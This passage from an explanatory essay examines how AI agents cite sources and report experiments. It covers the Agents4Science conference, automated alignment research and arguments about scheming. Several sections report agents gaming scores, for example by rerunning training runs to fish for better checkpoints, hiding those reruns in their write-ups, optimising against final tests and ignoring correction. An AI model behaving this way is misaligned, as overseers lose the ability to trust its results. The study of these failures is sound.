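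Hashes work less well for these sources, because harmless edits also change the hash. ConductAtlas (2026), a website that tracks changes to company documents, recorded a new hash for the Claude Sonnet 5 system card in July after 251 sentence-level changes, most of them to formatting. It also logged a change to OpenAI's web page for the GPT-5 system card, where the main difference was in the links to other articles. A new hash should therefore prompt a search for the cited passage. If the passage and its surrounding text are unchanged, the citation needs no correction.

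### Labour, copyright and invented notes

The manuscripts that Mocan and colleagues ran through RefVerifier had a median of about 60 cited claims. At ten minutes per claim, writing and checking the notes for a manuscript of that size would take ten hours. Mocan and colleagues put the cost of their automated check at about 1.2 cents per citation, or roughly 70 cents per manuscript, but someone still has to review its warnings. They suggest giving priority to citations that support central conclusions, numbers and choices of method.

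Access is another obstacle. RefVerifier found the full text of 86% of references in computer science and machine learning, but only 35% in biomedicine. It also sometimes downloaded the wrong paper, though 93% of its PDFs matched the reference. For some paywalled papers, it retrieved only the first pages and then marked the claim unsupported, when it should have warned that it couldn't read the full source.

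Copyright may prevent authors from sharing the files they save. They can usually publish the notes, with short quotations, page numbers and hashes, and leave out the PDFs. A reader with access to the same paper can compare hashes, though some publishers stamp each download with a date or a library's name, which changes the hash. Sending papers to a company's model for checking also raises copyright concerns, and privacy concerns if the manuscript is unpublished.

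An agent that fills in the whole form can also invent the notes, making up a passage, a page number or a statement that someone checked the claim. Even when it has the source, a model can get these details wrong. In the test on the Spanish plume papers, NotebookLM gave the wrong page for more than half of its accurate quotations.

Programs should therefore fill in every field they can. A download script can record the address, date and hash, and a text search can confirm the passage and page. The `checked` field is harder to protect, because an agent can type in a co-author's name. If each co-author has to approve notes from their own account, which the agent can't access, the agent can't add an approval itself. A co-author could still approve a note without reading the passage.

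## Research papers written from start to finish by AI agents

A co-author's approval means less when AI agents choose the topic, run the experiments and write the paper, because the humans involved may not have read any of the sources. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to produce a machine learning paper this way. Three failed, and the fourth led to a paper on AI safety that was accepted at Agents4Science 2025, an online conference for papers with AI first authors.

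### Six agents and a shared folder

Trehan and Chopra built six agents on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

1. An idea agent combined two published papers into a new research idea.
2. A hypothesis agent turned the idea into claims that an experiment could refute.
3. A planning agent wrote instructions for the experiments.
4. An evaluation agent judged whether the results tested the hypotheses.
5. A revision agent decided what to change after a failure.
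6. An outlining agent planned the paper.

Claude Code wrote and ran the code for the experiments and later expanded the outline into a full paper. The agents passed on their work through files in a shared folder.

Trehan and Chopra don't explain how Claude Code produced the paper's references or whether anyone checked them. The six agents could search the web only by sending a question to an OpenAI model, which returned its own answer instead of a catalogue record. Citation details obtained this way could contain the errors that Rao and Callison-Burch found in models with search.

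### The paper on jailbreak detection

The accepted paper, *The Consistency Confound*, is about jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. It tests whether *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning, can detect them. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and computes

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

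where *p<sub>k</sub>* is the share of answers in group *k*. Suppose a jailbreak prompt gets two refusals, two harmful answers and one evasive answer. The entropy is then about 1.05, and the program flags the prompt. If all five answers are the same refusal, the entropy is 0 and the prompt looks safe.

The agents set out to show that the method works. When it failed, the revision agent changed the project into a study of why it failed. Across two model families and two sets of test prompts, the method missed 85% to 98% of the jailbreaks. Between 73% and 97% of the misses occurred because the model gave nearly identical refusals. The paper concludes that better safety training can make this kind of detection worse.

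The result is less alarming than it sounds, because a model that refuses all five times has resisted the jailbreak. Most of the misses therefore let no harmful answer through. The conference's three AI reviewers and one human reviewer mainly criticised the narrow scope and weak comparisons. In Trehan and Chopra's summary of the reviews, no reviewer raises this objection or mentions the references.

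This project was also the easiest of the four. In a shorter version of *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, posted on the forum LessWrong, the two researchers explain that it only required sampling and analysing answers, while the other three required training complex models.

### Six recurring failures

Trehan and Chopra group the problems they saw into six kinds:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
| Falling back on training data | Told to search for the newest version of a library, the agent skipped the search and installed an old one |
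| Drifting from the plan | When training ran too slowly, the agent replaced the method under test with a simpler standard one |
| Losing track of earlier work | The agent used different settings from those in the plan |
| Declaring success too early | Agents called an experiment successful although it had run on dummy data |
| Lacking specialist knowledge | Agents went on to test a new method although the baseline scored 95% below its established level |
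| Poor scientific judgement | A test was so easy that both methods scored perfectly, and the agent ran it only once |

The list comes from observing four projects, so it doesn't show how common each failure is. But falling back on training data closely resembles citing from memory, and the example shows that telling an agent to search doesn't reliably prevent it.

None of the six is a citation error, but one of the failed projects began with something very close to an unsupported citation. The idea agent proposed that AI players of the card game Hanabi should learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners. It based this on the future-work section of a real paper. When Trehan and Chopra asked that paper's authors, they replied that they had meant something else and had not been thinking of entirely new partners. Checking that the paper existed would not have caught the misreading, which shaped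 the project before there was a reference list to check.

### What humans corrected

People chose which ideas to pursue and stopped most failed experiments, so the revision agent rarely ran. In the jailbreak project, they noticed faulty outputs and statistically insignificant results that the agents had not flagged. They also toned down the drafts, because Claude Code tended to describe the work as the first of its kind whatever the results.

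The conference required authors to disclose how much of the work AI had done. Trehan and Chopra rated the writing as at least 95% AI and described the human role as a final "sanity check" and minor copy-editing. But they also described two rounds of joint editing with Claude Code, one to improve the flow and one to temper exaggerated claims. If other authors filled in the form the same way, the conference's figures understate how much people contributed.

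### Flagged references at Agents4Science

The organisers of Agents4Science checked the references in every complete submission. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, report that the conference received 315 papers, 62 of them incomplete. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed the other 253. Human experts then reviewed the 79 highest-scoring papers, and the organisers accepted 48.

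A program extracted the title and other details of each reference, searched the web for a match, and flagged the reference if it found none. A notice on the paper's public review page listed a sample of the flagged entries. The program flagged at least one reference in 142 of the 253 papers (56%). By comparison, *Nature* describes an analysis of three computer science conferences in which 2.6% of papers from 2025 had a potentially hallucinated citation. That analysis covered only accepted papers, while the Agents4Science figure includes rejected ones.

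The 56% also includes an unknown number of false alarms, because Bianchi and colleagues report no manual check of the flags. In Stringhini and Blackburn's test, misread PDFs alone caused false alarms for about 1.2% of references. Suppose the Agents4Science program had the same rate, and each paper had 30 references. If false alarms fell at random, the share of papers with at least one would be

$$1 - 0.988^{30} \approx 0.30$$

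On these assumptions, only about 37% of papers would have a reference that really couldn't be found. The title search would have missed citations with correct titles but errors elsewhere, so the share with any faulty reference could be higher.

Even 37% would be far above the rate at ordinary conferences, and the authors' comments confirm the problem. One author wrote that "a high proportion of references were hallucinated or only loosely related" and needed substantial human oversight. These authors used models that are now more than a year old.

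Bianchi and colleagues also suggest that better papers had more human involvement. Submitting authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. If the rate among the 48 accepted papers had matched the rate among submissions, about eleven would have been in this group instead of about seven, a difference that could easily be chance.

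### Alignment papers from an automated generator

Some agent-written papers are never reviewed. *Automated Alignment Research, Abductively*, a LessWrong post, presents work by Liz Lemma, a program that reads one or more published papers and writes new ones in response. The post lists four papers on chatbot advertising and eighteen on alignment, the study of how to make AI systems behave as intended. The program wrote the four advertising papers in about 30 minutes, or eight minutes each, which can be less time than it takes to check a single cited claim.

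Most of the alignment papers present mathematical models. One paper, a response to work on training models to be safe, sets a separate limit for each category of harm and calculates how much is lost by tightening each limit. Another uses debate between AI systems as a warning signal, with disagreement triggering an expert audit.

The post explains one result from the advertising papers in detail. Suppose a chatbot can search the web with either of two queries, one more useful to the user and the other more profitable. Let Δ*V* be what the user loses from the profitable query, Δ*B* the extra revenue, and *w* the weight that the system gives to revenue. The chatbot then works against the user when

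$$0 < \Delta V < w\,\Delta B$$

The formula follows in one line if the system maximises the user's benefit plus *w* times revenue. It is correct, but it mostly restates that assumption, and perfect references wouldn't make it more informative.

The post's writer, who uses the name dhealy, admits that the papers contain assumptions that don't hold and conclusions that don't follow. Checking that the references exist would catch neither problem. The references could also have faults, since the post doesn't describe checking them. The program has the papers it responds to, so it can presumably cite those correctly, but it may cite everything else from memory. One title refers to "2026-Scale Evidence", although the post doesn't mention any experiments or data.

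In *The Abductive Frontier*, dhealy explains that the program wrote around 200 papers in a few days and also reviewed them. None scored above 70, and the mathematics papers scored lowest. To dhealy, this suggests a healthy review process, because language models are weaker at mathematics. But a program can give its own papers low scores without finding their mistakes.

dhealy assumes that each paper is worth a fifth of a human one and estimates the total value at about 20 human papers, though a fifth of 200 is 40. Neither number allows for the cost of checking. At ten hours per paper for the cited claims alone, the estimate used earlier for provenance notes, 200 papers would take 2,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work.

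### Write-ups that overstated their results

Newer and stronger models also misreport their own experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a method for training language models. The benchmark was SDPO, a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of SDPO's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5 found no real improvement.

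Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If a method has no effect and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will beat the true average by about 1.5 points. According to Owen and Bye, the models' transcripts show that both knew the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and for only some of the measures, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

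The write-ups also barely acknowledged existing work, even where the model's own reasoning showed that it had built on that work. This fault isn't among the four kinds defined earlier, and a program that checks a reference list can't detect missing references. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. It based its method on a partial reconstruction of SDPO but didn't mention SDPO in its write-up.

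Misreported results also turned up at Agents4Science. In one paper, the AI reviewers found that the abstract and the text named different genes as the best biomarker. In another, a statistic was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. A reviewer can find such contradictions from the paper alone, but catching an inflated number that appears consistently throughout requires comparing the paper with the raw output of the experiments.

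Trehan and Chopra traced some of their agents' false reports of success to this gap. The evaluation agent had relied on the coding agent's summaries instead of examining the raw logs. Their remedy is to judge results from the logs, which resembles taking citation details from a catalogue record. A program could also copy each number from the logs into the paper, so that no model has to retype it. That would prevent altered numbers, but it wouldn't reveal whether the agent had run the experiment ten times and reported only the best score.

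*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes another recent test, in which agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the original authors rejected both papers they produced. The agents had drifted from their instructions, persisted with dead ends and misjudged what counts as publishable research, so accurate reporting would not have been enough to make the papers acceptable. These failures overlap with those that Trehan and Chopra saw in older models.

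### Whether false references predict bad experiments

Agent-written papers can have false references and misreported results, but the evidence doesn't show that papers with one fault are more likely to have the other. Bianchi and colleagues don't compare the review scores of papers with and without flagged references. In the Epoch AI test, both write-ups inflated results and omitted credit to earlier work, but Owen and Bye don't report any invented references.

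The Agents4Science papers and reviews are public, so other researchers could make the comparison. If flags and acceptance were unrelated, about 27 of the 48 accepted papers would have at least one flag:

$$48 \times \frac{142}{253} \approx 27$$

A much lower number would suggest a link, but it would be hard to interpret because the organisers could see the flags and may have counted them against a paper. A better test would have people who haven't seen the reference lists rerun the code or compare the results with the logs. They would need about 160 papers in each group to reliably detect a difference of, say, 30% of papers with clean references having serious experimental errors and 45% of papers with false ones, but Agents4Science had 111 and 142.

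There is some reason to expect fabricated references and experimental errors in the same papers, because authors who don't look up their agent's references may not examine its logs either. The high rate of nonexistent references in arXiv's rejected submissions fits this explanation, but arXiv's moderators don't referee the experiments, so the rejections don't show whether those had errors too.

The link could also be weak, because the two faults arise differently. A lookup tool can prevent invented references without changing how the agent runs or reports its experiments. As more agents use such tools, false references will become rarer, and a reference list without any will be weaker evidence that someone checked the results. Careful research can also contain a false reference, as nearly happened to Hullman's friend.

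### What a person would have caught, and how long it would take

Neither Trehan and Chopra nor Bianchi and colleagues report how long their checks took. The times below are rough estimates for a paper with 30 references and 60 cited claims, assuming one minute per reference and ten minutes per claim.

| Fault | How a person would find it | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or corrupted citation, or mismatched identifier | Look up the title and compare the details | 30 minutes for the list |
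| Unsupported citation | Read the relevant passage of the source | 10 hours for all claims |
| Missing credit to earlier work | Ask a specialist, search the literature or read the agent's log | No fixed limit |
| Inflated result | Compare the paper with the raw logs, or repeat the experiment | Hours, or as long as the experiment |

The authors at Agents4Science could have caught nearly all the nonexistent references, since the organisers' program only did a search that anyone can do. Checking all 253 submissions at half an hour each would take the organisers about 127 hours, but each team of authors would need only half an hour per paper, and free software can do most of the checking.

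The misreading in the Hanabi project would have been much harder to catch, because the source was real and the agent had read its future-work section. A specialist might have noticed the mistake in ten minutes, but Trehan and Chopra learned of it only because they wrote to the paper's authors. Few teams could do that for every important source, and a well-known paper's authors could not answer everyone who asked.

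## Automated alignment research and what citation checks can show

AI agents also do alignment research by training other models and measuring the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The behaviours included deception, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong). Anthropic published the study in August.

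The agents tackled one kind of behaviour at a time:

1. Four agents searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five research agents then worked in parallel. Each read the survey and a leaderboard of results so far, searched the web and chose a training method.
3. The agent described its method in a short paper with at least five references. The system locked this paper before training, so the agent couldn't rewrite its reasoning to fit the result.
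4. Two monitors, also language models, read the agent's code. One looked for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on test data, and the other checked that the code matched the paper.
5. The agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it.

Each agent repeated steps 2 to 5 for up to 48 hours. The score on a benchmark was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed:

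$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

If the untrained model scores 0.5 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed 60% of the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this percentage across three to five benchmarks. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, although its ordinary average is 40%.

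For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods kept their gains on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours per idea proposing methods for seven of the behaviours, and the agents' best method beat theirs on all seven. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the humans closed 20%.

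The comparison gives the agents an advantage because the humans could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both points. After training, all ten winning models were worse at following precise instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 percentage points. They passed the study's check on general ability, but that check could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

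A monitor that read the agents' transcripts afterwards found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In two-thirds of these cases, the agent had rerun the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method, though the count includes only the cheating the monitor detected.

### References that nobody checked

The agents took most of their ideas from the literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on the approach of a single 2023 paper. In one comparison without internet access, agents with a literature survey closed 29.4% of the gap, compared with 20.7% for agents without one. But each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs differed by more than the 8.7 percentage points separating the two.

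Neither monitor compared the references with the sources. For the human ideas, by contrast, a second expert checked whether the cited work supported the proposal. The difference shows in the best methods against deception, because the agent and the human researcher both cited the same paper:

| | Agent's reference | Human's reference | arXiv record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title or method | Behavioural Consistency Training | Bias-augmented consistency training | Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought |
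| Authors | Chua & Evans | Chua et al. | Chua, Rees and five others |
| Year | 2025 | 2024 | 2024 |
| arXiv number | 2403.05518 | 2403.05518 | 2403.05518 |

The paper is *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, by Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024). None of its seven authors is named Evans. The agent's reference is a corrupted citation with the right identifier. It has a correct first author and a false co-author, the same pattern that Topaz and colleagues found. Its year is also inconsistent with the arXiv number, which dates from March 2024.

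The survey may have contributed to the error, because a sample entry identifies two of its sources only by arXiv number and year. If the entry for this paper looked similar, the agent had the right number and filled in the rest from memory. The paper abbreviates its method as BCT, so the agent may have guessed what the B stood for.

The agent did describe the method correctly, as training a model to answer under pressure the way it answers without pressure. Another of the agents' papers may have a more serious fault. It cites "Bowman et al. (2022)" to support training general dispositions instead of behaviour on particular tasks. The only 2022 paper by Bowman in the study's reference list is about ways to supervise AI on tasks that people find hard to judge. That seems an odd source for the point, but the abridged example gives no title, so a reader can't be sure which paper the agent meant.

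Neither fault affects the reported results, because the benchmarks measured the trained models directly and the literature was only a source of ideas to try. The same faults could affect a safety conclusion that relies on what earlier papers found.

### What researchers missed in the agents' logs

Arcadia Impact, an AI safety research organisation, examined three similar runs. In each, four to six Claude agents competed on a leaderboard, typically for about 16 hours, and produced a couple of hundred submissions. The researchers found that people who read the logs often formed wrong impressions. To get a second view, they copied an agent's conversation partway through a run and asked the copy about its goal. A judge model then rated how well the agent's answer and behaviour matched what the researchers wanted.

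In one run, the agents had to teach a model some invented concepts. Scores rose steadily, and the researcher in charge reported that every agent had stayed focused and done valuable work. But the interviews showed that one agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor, another had optimised directly against the test meant for final scoring, and a third had submitted more than ten near-identical versions to benefit from random variation in the scores.

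A run on backdoors, hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour, went much better. The agents reached the maximum score almost at once, so they designed harder tests for themselves and eventually found a backdoor that survived further training. But their descriptions became so full of their own jargon that the researchers struggled to verify the work.

In the worst run, the agents had to write a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed their opinions from Claude. Language models graded the drafts. The agents noticed that identical drafts received different grades, and they kept resubmitting the same text. The researchers told them to try something new, changed the scoring and supplied a different draft, but each time the agents went back to resubmitting. In a rerun, the researcher dismissed the whole effort as worthless, although one agent had collected and analysed relevant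 forum posts.

The researchers judged one run too favourably and another too harshly. Three runs are too few to show how common such mistakes are, and an agent's account of its own goals may be false. But these researchers had complete logs and knew the tasks well. If they overlooked open cheating, they could easily overlook an agent that misread a source.

### Why a safety assessment can mislead without sabotage

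*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this, in which Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on a behavioural audit, close to the released model's 72%.

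The four researchers, all at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could end in disaster even if the agents aren't *scheming*, meaning pursuing a hidden goal.

The argument starts from the premise that automated alignment research has to deliver an estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming. A low estimate is useful only if it is accurate.

Their next premise is that producing the estimate involves tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Researchers can't safely test a dangerous model by giving it the chance to do serious harm, so they use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models. They must then judge how much they can infer from that evidence about the model they care about.

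Errors in these judgements go unnoticed, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this to happen more often with agents than with people. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Agents produce far more work than people can review carefully, and their later arguments may be too complex for anyone to follow.

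The errors are also shared, because agents built on the same model have the same training and weaknesses, their papers rely on common assumptions, and their human reviewers have common biases. Arcadia Impact's rerun of the blog-post task with a different Claude model supports this. In both runs, the agents resubmitted identical drafts and chose the same unusual statistic as their main evidence, the share of code that Claude had contributed to a tool for testing AI systems. Agreement between two such runs is much weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated teams.

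Combined evidence can look stronger than it is when the papers behind it share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest a new model isn't scheming, all relying on the same theory of how models behave. If the theory is wrong, none of the ten supports that conclusion, even if each paper is otherwise correct.

In alignment research, a mistake might come to light only after someone has deployed a dangerous model, whereas in most sciences later work would expose it. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (Griffin, 2026) describes the underlying trade-off, in which the most direct tests of a system's effects tend to be the least safe.

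The account of how a safety assessment could go wrong is convincing, but it includes no estimate of how likely such a failure is. The size of the problem depends largely on how many errors the reports share.

### Ten reports and one misread paper

Suppose ten reports each give a different reason to believe that a new model is safe, and the conclusion fails only if all ten are wrong. Each report has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

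$$0.1^{10} = 0.0000000001$$

or one in ten billion.

Now suppose all ten rely on the same earlier paper. There is a 5% chance that the agents misread it, and a misreading would make every report wrong. To keep each report's total risk at 10%, let *q* be its chance of being wrong for some other reason when the agents read the paper correctly:

$$0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, \quad \text{so } q \approx 0.053$$

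The chance that all ten are wrong is then

$$0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^{10} \approx 0.05$$

or one in twenty, which is 500 million times higher. Any single report is exactly as reliable as before. Ninety more reports that rely on the same paper would leave the risk at 5%.

The shared flaw also makes the collection look better most of the time. With independent errors, the chance that all ten reports are right is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or 35%. With the shared flaw, it is 0.95 × 0.947<sup>10</sup>, or 55%. Even an auditor who catches every error will find none more often, and this could encourage trust in the next collection.

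### Measurable tasks, discounts and delegation

One reply to Bowkis and colleagues is to automate the parts of alignment research where results can be scored reliably. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports that agents outperformed human researchers at training a strong model with supervision only from a weaker one. Chen and colleagues argue that their task is comparatively safe to automate because they test methods on a benchmark rather than relying on a fallible person's judgment. If an agent misreads a paper, the resulting method will probably score badly and be discarded.

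This is a good answer for part of the field if the score measures the right thing. To test what happens when it doesn't, Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes. The best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other.

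Using several benchmarks reduces the problem, but someone still has to judge whether they cover enough. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claims to failures that people can already measure. Arcadia Impact's best run was the one in which the agents had no score left to optimize, so having a score doesn't always improve the research.

A broader version of this reply is that much alignment research is ordinary experimental science, which people have judged well in the past. Agents could do that work first and use it to test and improve methods for the harder questions. This order seems sensible, but it postpones the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

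Some readers of their paper object that people will simply trust agents' research less. On this view, the main cost is wasted effort, because a million papers by agents might change experts' minds only as much as a few thousand by people. That is plausible, but the discount has to be of the right kind. Suppose a cautious reader triples each report's risk to 30% and still treats the errors as independent. The chance that all ten are wrong is then

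$$0.3^{10} \approx 0.000006$$

which is still thousands of times too low if the reports share the flaw. Treating the ten reports as little more than one would solve the problem, but only a reader who knows what they have in common can tell when to do that.

Another reply is that full verification is the wrong goal. Scientists constantly rely on experiments they never repeat. People could delegate to agents in the same way if the agents handled cases their rules don't settle and behaved predictably in unusual situations, and if people could find and correct the agents' mistakes.

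These conditions are useful for deciding which tasks to delegate. Predictability alone isn't enough, since the agents in the blog-post task failed predictably, in the same way twice, but didn't accept correction. Applying the conditions also requires finding an agent's mistakes, which Bowkis and colleagues expect to become difficult, so they require much of the checking they were supposed to replace.

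### From a real source to a sound conclusion

Citation checks address only the early steps between a source and a safety conclusion. The paper by Chua and colleagues shows how the difficulty increases:

| Question | Example | How to answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist as described? | arXiv 2403.05518 is a 2024 paper by Chua and colleagues | A program compares the records in seconds |
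| Does it support the sentence? | Training against one bias also reduced other biases | A person reads the relevant passage in minutes |
| Is the safety conclusion sound? | This training will stop a new model from deceiving users | Experts weigh all the evidence and may still disagree |

The example sentence about other biases passes a support check. Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo against one bias, and its biased reasoning fell by an average of 37% on eight other biases that weren't in the training. The conclusion about deception doesn't follow, because it concerns a different behaviour in a different model and because a 37% reduction leaves most of the biased reasoning in place.

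A report can also cite Chua and colleagues' paper correctly, describe its findings accurately and still mislead by omission. Chen and colleagues point to a 2026 paper by Africa and Mani as evidence that consistency training can reinforce a model's existing bad tendencies. If the report left this out, checking its reference to Chua and colleagues would not reveal the omission.

A support check is most valuable when many reports depend on the same source. Suppose a reader has an 80% chance of noticing the misread paper in the ten-report example, and finds nothing wrong. The chance of the shared flaw falls from 5% to

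$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.2}{0.05 \times 0.2 + 0.95} \approx 0.01$$

Carefully reading one paper thus removes four-fifths of a risk that ninety more reports would not have reduced. A person or a quite different model should do the reading, because the model that misread the paper may misread it again. This only works for flaws that can be traced to a cited source, because an assumption that the agents share but never state won't appear in any reference list.

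### False references, clean lists and careful work

Readers take false references as a sign of careless work and a clean reference list as a sign of careful work. These two inferences differ in strength, as a hypothetical example shows.

Suppose half of all papers are careful, and that 5% of careful papers and 30% of careless ones contain a false reference. The chance that a paper with a false reference is careless is

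$$\frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.05} \approx 0.86$$

The chance that a paper with a clean list is careful is only

$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.70} \approx 0.58$$

A false reference therefore moves the estimate far from 50%, but a clean list hardly changes it, because most careless papers in this example have clean lists too.

The best method against deception shows that inferring a bad experiment from a bad reference can fail. The agent behind the method was careless with a reference, but the monitors and a separate scoring program controlled the experiment. The human idea came with a correct citation of the same paper but closed much less of the gap. One pair of papers proves little, but it suggests that a false reference is more informative about an experiment when the same person or agent handled both without outside controls.

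The second inference weakens further once every pipeline runs an automatic checker. Suppose the checker corrects or removes the false references in 98% of affected papers. Only 0.1% of careful papers and 0.6% of careless ones then still have one, and the chance that a paper with a clean list is careful falls to

$$\frac{0.999}{0.999 + 0.994} \approx 0.501$$

A reference list with no false citations is now almost no evidence of the research's quality, because careless teams can use a citation checker to produce one as easily as careful teams can. It does save readers the time of confirming that the sources exist. The few false references that remain are still strong evidence of carelessness, and may be stronger than before if they mean that someone skipped or ignored the checker.

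Automatic checking also changes which errors remain. An agent that revises its paper until it passes the check will remove false titles and names, but it may replace an invented source with a real paper that covers a similar subject but does not support the claim. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect from training on human approval.

### What a pipeline should disclose about its sources

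An outside auditor needs the information that a clean final list conceals. A provenance note shows who or what checked each important claim, but the auditor also has to see how the whole pipeline used its sources. Its operators should publish:

- **Faults found before the final version.** They should report how many references the checker flagged, corrected or removed, and what happened to the sentences that relied on them. One pipeline may have started with 1% false references and another with 30%, although both end with none.
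- **How the agents used each source.** An agent may have read the full paper, only the abstract or another agent's summary, or it may have cited the paper from memory. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an entry in the shared survey could stand in for the paper itself.
- **What the reports have in common.** A list of the papers, summaries, datasets and models behind each report would let an auditor begin with the source that most conclusions depend on.
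- **Failed attempts and contrary evidence.** Readers need to know how many attempts lie behind a reported result, and which relevant papers the agents found but didn't cite.

Complete logs are no substitute for these disclosures, as Arcadia Impact's misjudged runs show.

The short papers in the Anthropic study would be a good place to start checking citations. The 1,601 papers have at least five references each, or at least 8,005 in total. A conference scan with RefChecker cost $0.04 per paper, so checking that these references exist would cost about $64. A person could then check whether the cited sources support the claims for 100 of the citations, which would take about 17 hours at ten minutes each. If Anthropic released all the papers, outsiders could measure an error rate for AI safety references, which the field seems to lack.
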